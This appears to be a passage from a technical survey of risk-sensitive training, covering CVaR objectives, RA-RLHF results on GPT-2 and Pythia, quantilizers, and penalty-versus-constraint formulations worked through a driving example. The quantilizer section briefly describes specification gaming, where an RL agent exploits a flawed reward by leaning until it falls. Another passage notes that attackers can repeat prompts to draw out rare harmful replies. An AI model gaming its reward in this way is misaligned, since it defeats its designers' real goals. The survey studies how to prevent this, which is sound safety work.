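The method first trains on the whole batch so that the model also learns from successes. It then reduces the batch at a constant rate until only a chosen share remains, such as the worst 40% (CVaR_0.6). For example, if the reduction runs from round 30 to round 95 of 100, the method keeps about 70% of the batch halfway through the reduction.

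The researchers tested the method on completing film reviews positively and on continuing two sets of often toxic texts without toxicity. The table gives average scores for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the hardest test prompts. Higher scores are better, and the ranges are standard deviations over three training seeds.

| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
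| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The two toxicity results are clear, but the larger gain on film reviews is less certain because scores varied so much between seeds. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the score on difficult reviews rose from −1.51 to −1.11, but this result comes from a single training run.

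These scores average over prompts that were already negative or toxic, so they measure how well the model handles difficult prompts on average, not the CVaR of its replies. A model could score well and still occasionally give a terrible reply to an ordinary prompt. Training has a similar limitation, because the lowest scores in a mixed batch may come from the hardest prompts rather than from unusually bad replies.

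Chaudhary and colleagues found that RA-RLHF also did better than ordinary RLHF across all prompts. Narrowing the training data from the worst 40% of replies to the worst 20% raised the average review score from 1.57 to 1.76. This may be because difficult prompts leave the most room for improvement. However, RA-RLHF was slightly less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of ordinary text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF.

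In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) retested RA-RLHF and proposed a single model whose caution a developer can adjust after training. During training, the method draws a different tail share for each prompt and gives it to the model as an extra input. A second network predicts the threshold ν in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The method defines the tail separately for each prompt, so a difficult prompt cannot fill the tail by itself.

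The main tests used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. The table shows the average score of the worst 20% of replies (CVaR_0.8) and of the worst 80% (CVaR_0.2), where higher scores are better.

| Training | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Worst 80% | Positive reviews: worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
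| RA-RLHF on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For harmlessness, training on the worst 10% greatly improved the tail without lowering the broader score. For film reviews, it seemed to improve the tail but lower the broader score, though the standard deviations were about 0.25, so this trade-off is uncertain.

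The adjustable model nearly matched separately trained ones while adding about 1% to the parameter count. Liu and colleagues also report comparable performance on larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is still far smaller than the leading commercial models.

Most of these scores come from automatic reward and cost models. As a check, Liu and colleagues used another language model, Gemma 4, to compare replies. It rated the separately trained models' replies as more harmless in 52% to 56% of comparisons. They did no human evaluation. They also have no rule for choosing how cautious the model should be, and they warn that someone could deliberately choose a less cautious setting.

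### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far a policy can move from imitation, without a KL penalty. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for systems whose goals leave out something their designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks possible actions by a written goal and picks at random from the top share q of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. With q = 1 it only imitates, and as q approaches zero it chooses the highest-ranked action that the person might take.

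Let D(a) be the imitated policy's probability of action a, and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. Therefore

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

for every action. If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, multiplying by c(a) and summing over actions gives

E_Q[c] = Σ_a Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q

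If an imitated policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 actions, a quantilizer based on that policy with q = 0.1 causes one at most once in 1,000, even if the designer does not know what the disaster is.

CVaR rests on the same limit, since it is the worst average over reweightings that give no run a weight above 1/(1 − α). A quantilizer with q = 1 − α is one such reweighting, so for every hidden cost c,

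E_Q[c] ≤ CVaR_(1−q)(c under D)

For costs that are never negative, this bound is at least as tight as E_D[c]/q. With q = 0.01 and a disaster probability of 0.05, dividing by q gives a useless limit of 5 disasters per action, while CVaR_0.99 gives 1. Both methods use the reweighting, CVaR to measure the worst outcomes and a quantilizer to choose actions.

A KL penalty limits the probability of any single output much more loosely than a quantilizer does. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if rewards lie between −B and B, the best policy can multiply an output's probability by at most exp(2B/β). With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 485 million, compared with 10 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Since no probability can exceed 1, the larger limit constrains only extremely rare outputs.

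The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the imitated policy. A language model trained on internet text may already produce harmful replies, and the quantilizer could make them up to 1/q times as common. The guarantee can also fail if some actions have hidden benefits, because these offset hidden costs in the average. Suppose half of a person's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden cost of 100. The average hidden effect is zero, but if the harmful actions are ranked highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always chooses one of them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that quantilizers give the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited, but not in general.

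Carey tested quantilizers, which cloned only the demonstrations with the highest written reward, in three games where that reward differed from the real goal. They beat reinforcement learning in all three. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, and the reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. However, quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in that game, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

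In language generation, the bound is useful only if the quantilizer ranks whole replies. If it uses q = 0.5 for each token, a 20-token reply could become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A developer could instead generate 100 complete replies and choose one at random from the ten highest-scoring. This makes no reply more than ten times as likely, but it takes 100 times as much computation. Training a model to behave this way directly is harder, and an article in Forethought's newsletter describes it as an open problem.

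### Where the comparison with robot control breaks down

The safety cost of a language model's reply usually comes from another learned model, which makes mistakes, whereas a robot's often comes from something a sensor can measure, such as a collision. Dai and colleagues' final cost model classified about 86% of test replies correctly. If it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless replies, and 2.45% of replies were harmful, only about 13% of the replies it flagged would be harmful. Its flags might be more reliable for the highest-scoring replies, but a CVaR method would still train partly on false alarms. It would also miss harmful replies that the cost model rated as safe.

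Users can also search for a model's weaknesses. An average or CVaR over a fixed set of prompts describes the risk only if real users send similar prompts. If a model fails on 1% of test prompts, an attacker who finds one of them may succeed every time. Attackers can also repeat a prompt, and one that produces a harmful reply with probability 0.001 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Adding successful attacks to the training data, as Dai and colleagues did, covers only the attacks that someone has found.

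Finally, the harm may occur after the run has ended. A collision happens during the robot's trajectory, so a simulator can include it in the cost. Wrong medical advice causes harm only if someone follows it, and the effects may take weeks to appear. The same reply could be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another. Dai and colleagues' method scores single replies rather than longer conversations, so it can miss a harmful plan that a user assembles from several innocuous answers.

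## When the three formulations agree and when they differ

In simple problems, imitation learning with a tail-risk term, a reward term or a constraint can produce the same policy. The three methods can also produce very different policies, even with the same costs and expert.

### One template

Let L(π, π_E) be an imitation loss, such as GAIL's objective or the cloning loss, and let R(π) be a measure of risk. The developer either gives the risk a weight w,

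min over π of { L(π, π_E) + w R(π) }

or sets a limit b on it:

min over π of L(π, π_E), subject to R(π) ≤ b

| Method | Risk R(π) | Weight or limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL | CVaR of the discriminator's cost | Fixed weight λ_CVaR |
| RS-GAIL | CVaR of the expert's unknown cost | Limit equal to the expert's CVaR |
| Reward-augmented imitation learning | Expected penalty | Fixed weight |
| Imitation under a stated limit | Expected safety cost, or its CVaR | Limit chosen by the developer |

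A Lagrange multiplier turns the limited problem's objective into L + λ(R − b). If λ is fixed, λb is the same for every policy and can be dropped, which leaves the weighted problem with w = λ. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) therefore describes a fixed penalty as the Lagrangian method with the multiplier's step size set to zero. Setting α to 0 turns a tail term into an expected penalty, because CVaR_0 is the mean.

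RAIL and RS-GAIL both learn the cost function, but RS-GAIL adds a limit and takes the expert's tail into account when learning that function. The two can therefore produce different policies even at the same fixed weight. If the cost function were known, the expert's CVaR would be a constant, and subtracting it would not change the best policy at a given weight. Lazzati and Metelli write both methods as one problem in which any shortfall from the expert's CVaR has an infinite penalty, though they note that RAIL actually matches the mean while optimising CVaR.

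The objective and the limit can also switch roles. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) makes reward the objective and limits how far the policy departs from the actions people took when they intervened. The limit, which has a separate multiplier for each state, is proportional to the standard deviation of those actions, so it is looser where people acted less consistently.

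### Solving the two-road example

The bridge road has a mean cost of 15 and a CVaR_0.9 of 60, and the safe road always costs 16. Without an imitation term, the driver minimises expected cost plus whatever the developer adds.

| Addition | Trips on the bridge | Accident probability | Mean cost | CVaR_0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.05 | 15 | 60 |
| Accident penalty above 20 | 0% | 0 | 16 | 16 |
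| CVaR_0.9 weight above 1/44 | 0% | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Limit of 0.01 on accident probability | 20% | 0.01 | 15.8 | 25.4 |

An accident penalty of w raises the bridge's mean cost to 15 + 0.05w, which exceeds the safe road's cost of 16 once w is above 20. Adding CVaR_0.9 to the objective with weight v also makes the safe road the better choice once v is above 1/44. Under the limit of 0.01 on accident probability, the driver can take the bridge on a share q of trips as long as 0.05q is at most 0.01, so q is 0.2. The worst 10% of trips then consist of the 1% with accidents and 9% on the safe road, and they cost an average of (0.01 × 110 + 0.09 × 16) / 0.1 = 25.4.

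The penalty causes a jump because the objective, 16 + (0.05w − 1)q, is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end or the other, except at w = 20, where every mixture ties. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third. If the weights on the two required regions are low, the agent spends too little time in at least one of them. If the weight on either is high, it never leaves that region. At the one weight in between, every policy ties. They explain that a problem without constraints always has a deterministic best policy, while a constrained one often needs a random mixture.

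To fix this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multiplier after training and let the policy respond to it. In the two-road example, the driver would keep switching roads, as in primal-dual training. They prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with probability 1, provided that some policy could meet it with some margin.

A weight on CVaR never makes a mixture the best choice, although a limit of 25.4 on CVaR_0.9 selects the 20% mixture. At v = 1/44 both roads score 16.364, but the 20% mixture scores 16.377, because its CVaR of 25.4 is higher than the weighted average of the two roads' CVaRs, 24.8. It is higher because the bridge's worst 10% of trips includes ordinary trips that cost 10, and in the mixture's worst 10% these are replaced by safe-road trips that cost 16.

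Ramirez and colleagues prove the same kind of result for the small problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Every fixed weight on sin x gives x = 0 or x = π/2, never the right answer, arcsin ε. Plain multiplier updates also fail to converge here, so Ramirez and colleagues used a damped version, which found the answer for every value of ε they tested.

They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes reached the target with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, and that penalties are better for soft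 preferences or when there is no clear threshold.

A penalty that applies only to the excess over a limit need not cause a jump. If the driver's penalty is w(0.05q − 0.01)⁺, any w above 20 gives exactly the 20% mixture. But the developer has to specify the limit, and because the penalty depends on an average over many trips, the developer cannot simply apply it to each accident.

### How the expert's habit changes the answer

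Now add an imitation term, the KL divergence from the driver's choices to the expert's, with a weight of 1. If the expert takes the bridge on a share e of trips, the best share q under an accident penalty satisfies

q / (1 − q) = e / (1 − e) × exp(1 − 0.05w)

The table gives the share of trips on the bridge. At w = 20, the driver's share exactly matches the expert's, whatever the expert's share is. At other weights, the driver's share changes gradually instead of jumping.

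| Addition | No imitation term | Expert takes the bridge on 80% of trips | Expert takes it on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92% | 13% |
| Accident penalty of 30 | 0% | 71% | 3% |
| CVaR_0.9 weight of 0.05 | 0% | 51% | 1% |
| Accident limit of 0.01 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| CVaR_0.9 limit equal to the expert's | Depends on the expert | 80% | 5% |

With the reckless expert, an accident penalty that was high enough to keep the driver off the bridge now leaves the driver using it on most trips. The accident limit still keeps bridge use at 20% of trips, but the multiplier that enforces it rises from 20 to about 75. With the cautious expert, the driver stays below the accident limit, so the multiplier is zero. A limit equal to the expert's CVaR, which RS-GAIL is designed to meet when the cost is known, reproduces each expert's habit.

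The choice of imitation loss matters most when the expert always takes the bridge. Suppose the only other term is the accident penalty, with weight w = 60. The KL divergence is infinite for any policy that sometimes takes the safe road, so the imitator stays on the bridge. With the cloning loss, −log q, the bridge share is 20/w, or 33%. With GAIL's loss, it is about 5% if entropy has no weight. A developer therefore cannot carry a penalty weight over from one imitation method to another.

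### Why a per-step penalty cannot replace CVaR

An expected penalty is a sum over steps, so a given event adds the same amount whatever happened earlier in the run. CVaR counts a run's total only if it is high enough to fall in the tail, so the same event can matter in one run and not in another.

A driver makes a trip with two legs. The first leg adds either no delay or 50 minutes, with equal probability, and ends at the same junction either way. For the second leg, the driver can take the main road, which always adds 10 minutes, or a short cut, which adds nothing with probability 0.8 and 40 minutes with probability 0.2. The short cut adds 8 minutes on average.

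| Choice on the second leg | Mean | CVaR_0.9 | Mean + 0.1 × CVaR_0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the main road | 35 | 60 | 41 |
| Always the short cut | 33 | 90 | 42 |
| Short cut only after a clear first leg | 34 | 60 | 40 |

The best driver takes the short cut only after a clear first leg, when even a blocked short cut cannot put the trip among the worst 10%. No fixed penalty on the short cut produces this behaviour. The driver always takes the short cut if the penalty is below 2 minutes and never takes it if the penalty is above 2 minutes. At exactly 2 minutes, all choices tie, so the penalty does not single out the best one.

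The right penalty depends on the running total. The best policy's VaR_0.9 is 60, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula adds a penalty of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 minute for each minute above that threshold. After a clear first leg, the short cut adds no penalty. After a delay, it has a 0.2 chance of taking the total to 90, so the expected penalty is 6 minutes. This raises the short cut's penalized time to 14 minutes and makes the main road better.

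Luo and Delage describe the general form of this remedy. The learner adds the running total to the state and receives a single penalty at the end of the run, or the algorithm spreads the penalty over the steps. *Return Capping* (2025) proves that maximising the average capped total reward gives a policy with the best CVaR if the cap equals that policy's VaR. The developer does not know this VaR in advance, so the algorithm has to estimate it.

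*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the accumulated safety cost to the state. Suitably designed penalties then make the weighted problem equivalent to one with a CVaR or VaR limit. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed tracking a running risk level instead of the running total. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains that this approach can return a suboptimal policy.

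Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. If two per-step rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one reward's total over a run is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. A per-step reward therefore cannot apply a nonlinear function to the total, as CVaR's formula does with its threshold. Skalse and Abate also prove that, except in trivial cases, no per-step reward ranks all policies in the same order as a constrained problem does.

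Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking of policies to match because, for any deterministic, memoryless policy, some per-step reward makes it optimal. A developer who already knew the best such policy could write that reward, but training often ends with an imperfect policy, so the ranking of the others matters too. The result also has exceptions in particular environments. For example, if clear and delayed first legs ended at different junctions, penalizing the short cut only at the second junction would be enough. Writing this penalty requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the penalty may fail in another environment.

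Expected penalties and expected safety costs can both be calculated from the occupancy measure, but CVaR usually cannot. In *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025) treat ordinary expected-cost and constrained problems as cases of minimizing a loss that is convex in the occupancy measure. They apply a risk measure such as CVaR to uncertainty about the environment, much as BROIL does for uncertainty about the reward. A developer can therefore limit average harm while also being cautious about an uncertain model of the environment.

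### What each formulation needs and how it fails

| | RAIL | RS-GAIL | Hand-written penalty | Stated safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Yes | Yes, with enough runs from the expert's tail | Yes, for the imitation loss | Yes, for the imitation loss |
| Cost signal | Learned by the discriminator | Learned by the discriminator | A penalty for each hazard | A safety cost or a set of safe actions |
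| Limit | None | The expert's CVaR | None | Chosen by the developer |
| Examples of failure | The imitator's own unusual runs | Unusual runs from both imitator and expert | Penalised events, in simulation or recordings | Violations in training, unless the safe actions are known |
| Guarantee | None on the true cost | CVaR no worse than the expert's, if the exact problem is solved | None on how often accidents happen | The limit holds if the exact problem is solved |
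| Unsafe expert | Copies common dangers, may reduce rare ones | Allows as much tail risk as the expert took | Reduces the danger if the weight outweighs imitation | Keeps to the limit by departing from the expert |
| Hazard missing from the demonstrations | Avoids it only if it looks unfamiliar | Avoids it only if it looks unfamiliar | Can avoid it if the penalty covers it | Can avoid it if the safety cost covers it |
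| Wrong cost | Penalises harmless but unusual behaviour | Misjudges which runs are the worst | May ignore the hazard or overreact to it | Can meet the limit on paper while doing more harm |

The same measurement error affects penalties and limits differently. Suppose the trip costs are right but a faulty sensor misses half of the bridge's accidents. With no imitation term, a penalty of 30 now adds only 0.75 to the bridge's mean cost, so the driver switches from never using the bridge to always using it. A penalty of 50 still keeps the driver off it. Under the 0.01 limit, the driver doubles the share of trips on the bridge to 40%, and the true accident probability doubles to 0.02. A large enough penalty can therefore keep the driver off the bridge despite the error, but the developer then gives up the bridge's lower average cost.

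### Which comparisons researchers have run

Lacotte and colleagues compared GAIL, RAIL and RS-GAIL on the same noisy tasks, which provides direct evidence on the two kinds of tail term. Javed and colleagues compared RAIL with PG-BROIL, though PG-BROIL had more information. Fukazawa and colleagues tested cloning with and without a CVaR term, using recorded rewards.

The closest comparison of penalties and limits is the racing test by Cao and Borrelli. They also compared fixed penalties with interleaving on a simpler problem, steering a simulated mass towards a target within limits on position, speed and force, where they could calculate the best safe plan. Raising the penalty weight from 10 to 1,000 cut the share of runs that broke the limits from 49% to 1%. The distance from the best plan fell from 0.39 to 0.11 at a weight of 100, then rose to 0.19 at 1,000. With interleaving, at most 1%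 of runs broke the limits, and the distance was 0.14 to 0.18. In this test, interleaving therefore avoided the search for a weight but did not get as close to the best plan as the penalty with a weight of 100.

Dai and colleagues compared fixed weights with a multiplier for language models, and McCarthy and colleagues compared limits on the mean with limits on CVaR in reinforcement learning without demonstrations. None of these experiments tests RAIL or RS-GAIL against a hand-written penalty or a stated limit on the same task. The published scores are not comparable, because the driving studies count collisions and other violations while the RAIL studies report trajectory costs. Such a test would have to account for the extra information in a penalty or safety cost, since RAIL and RS-GAIL receive only demonstrations.
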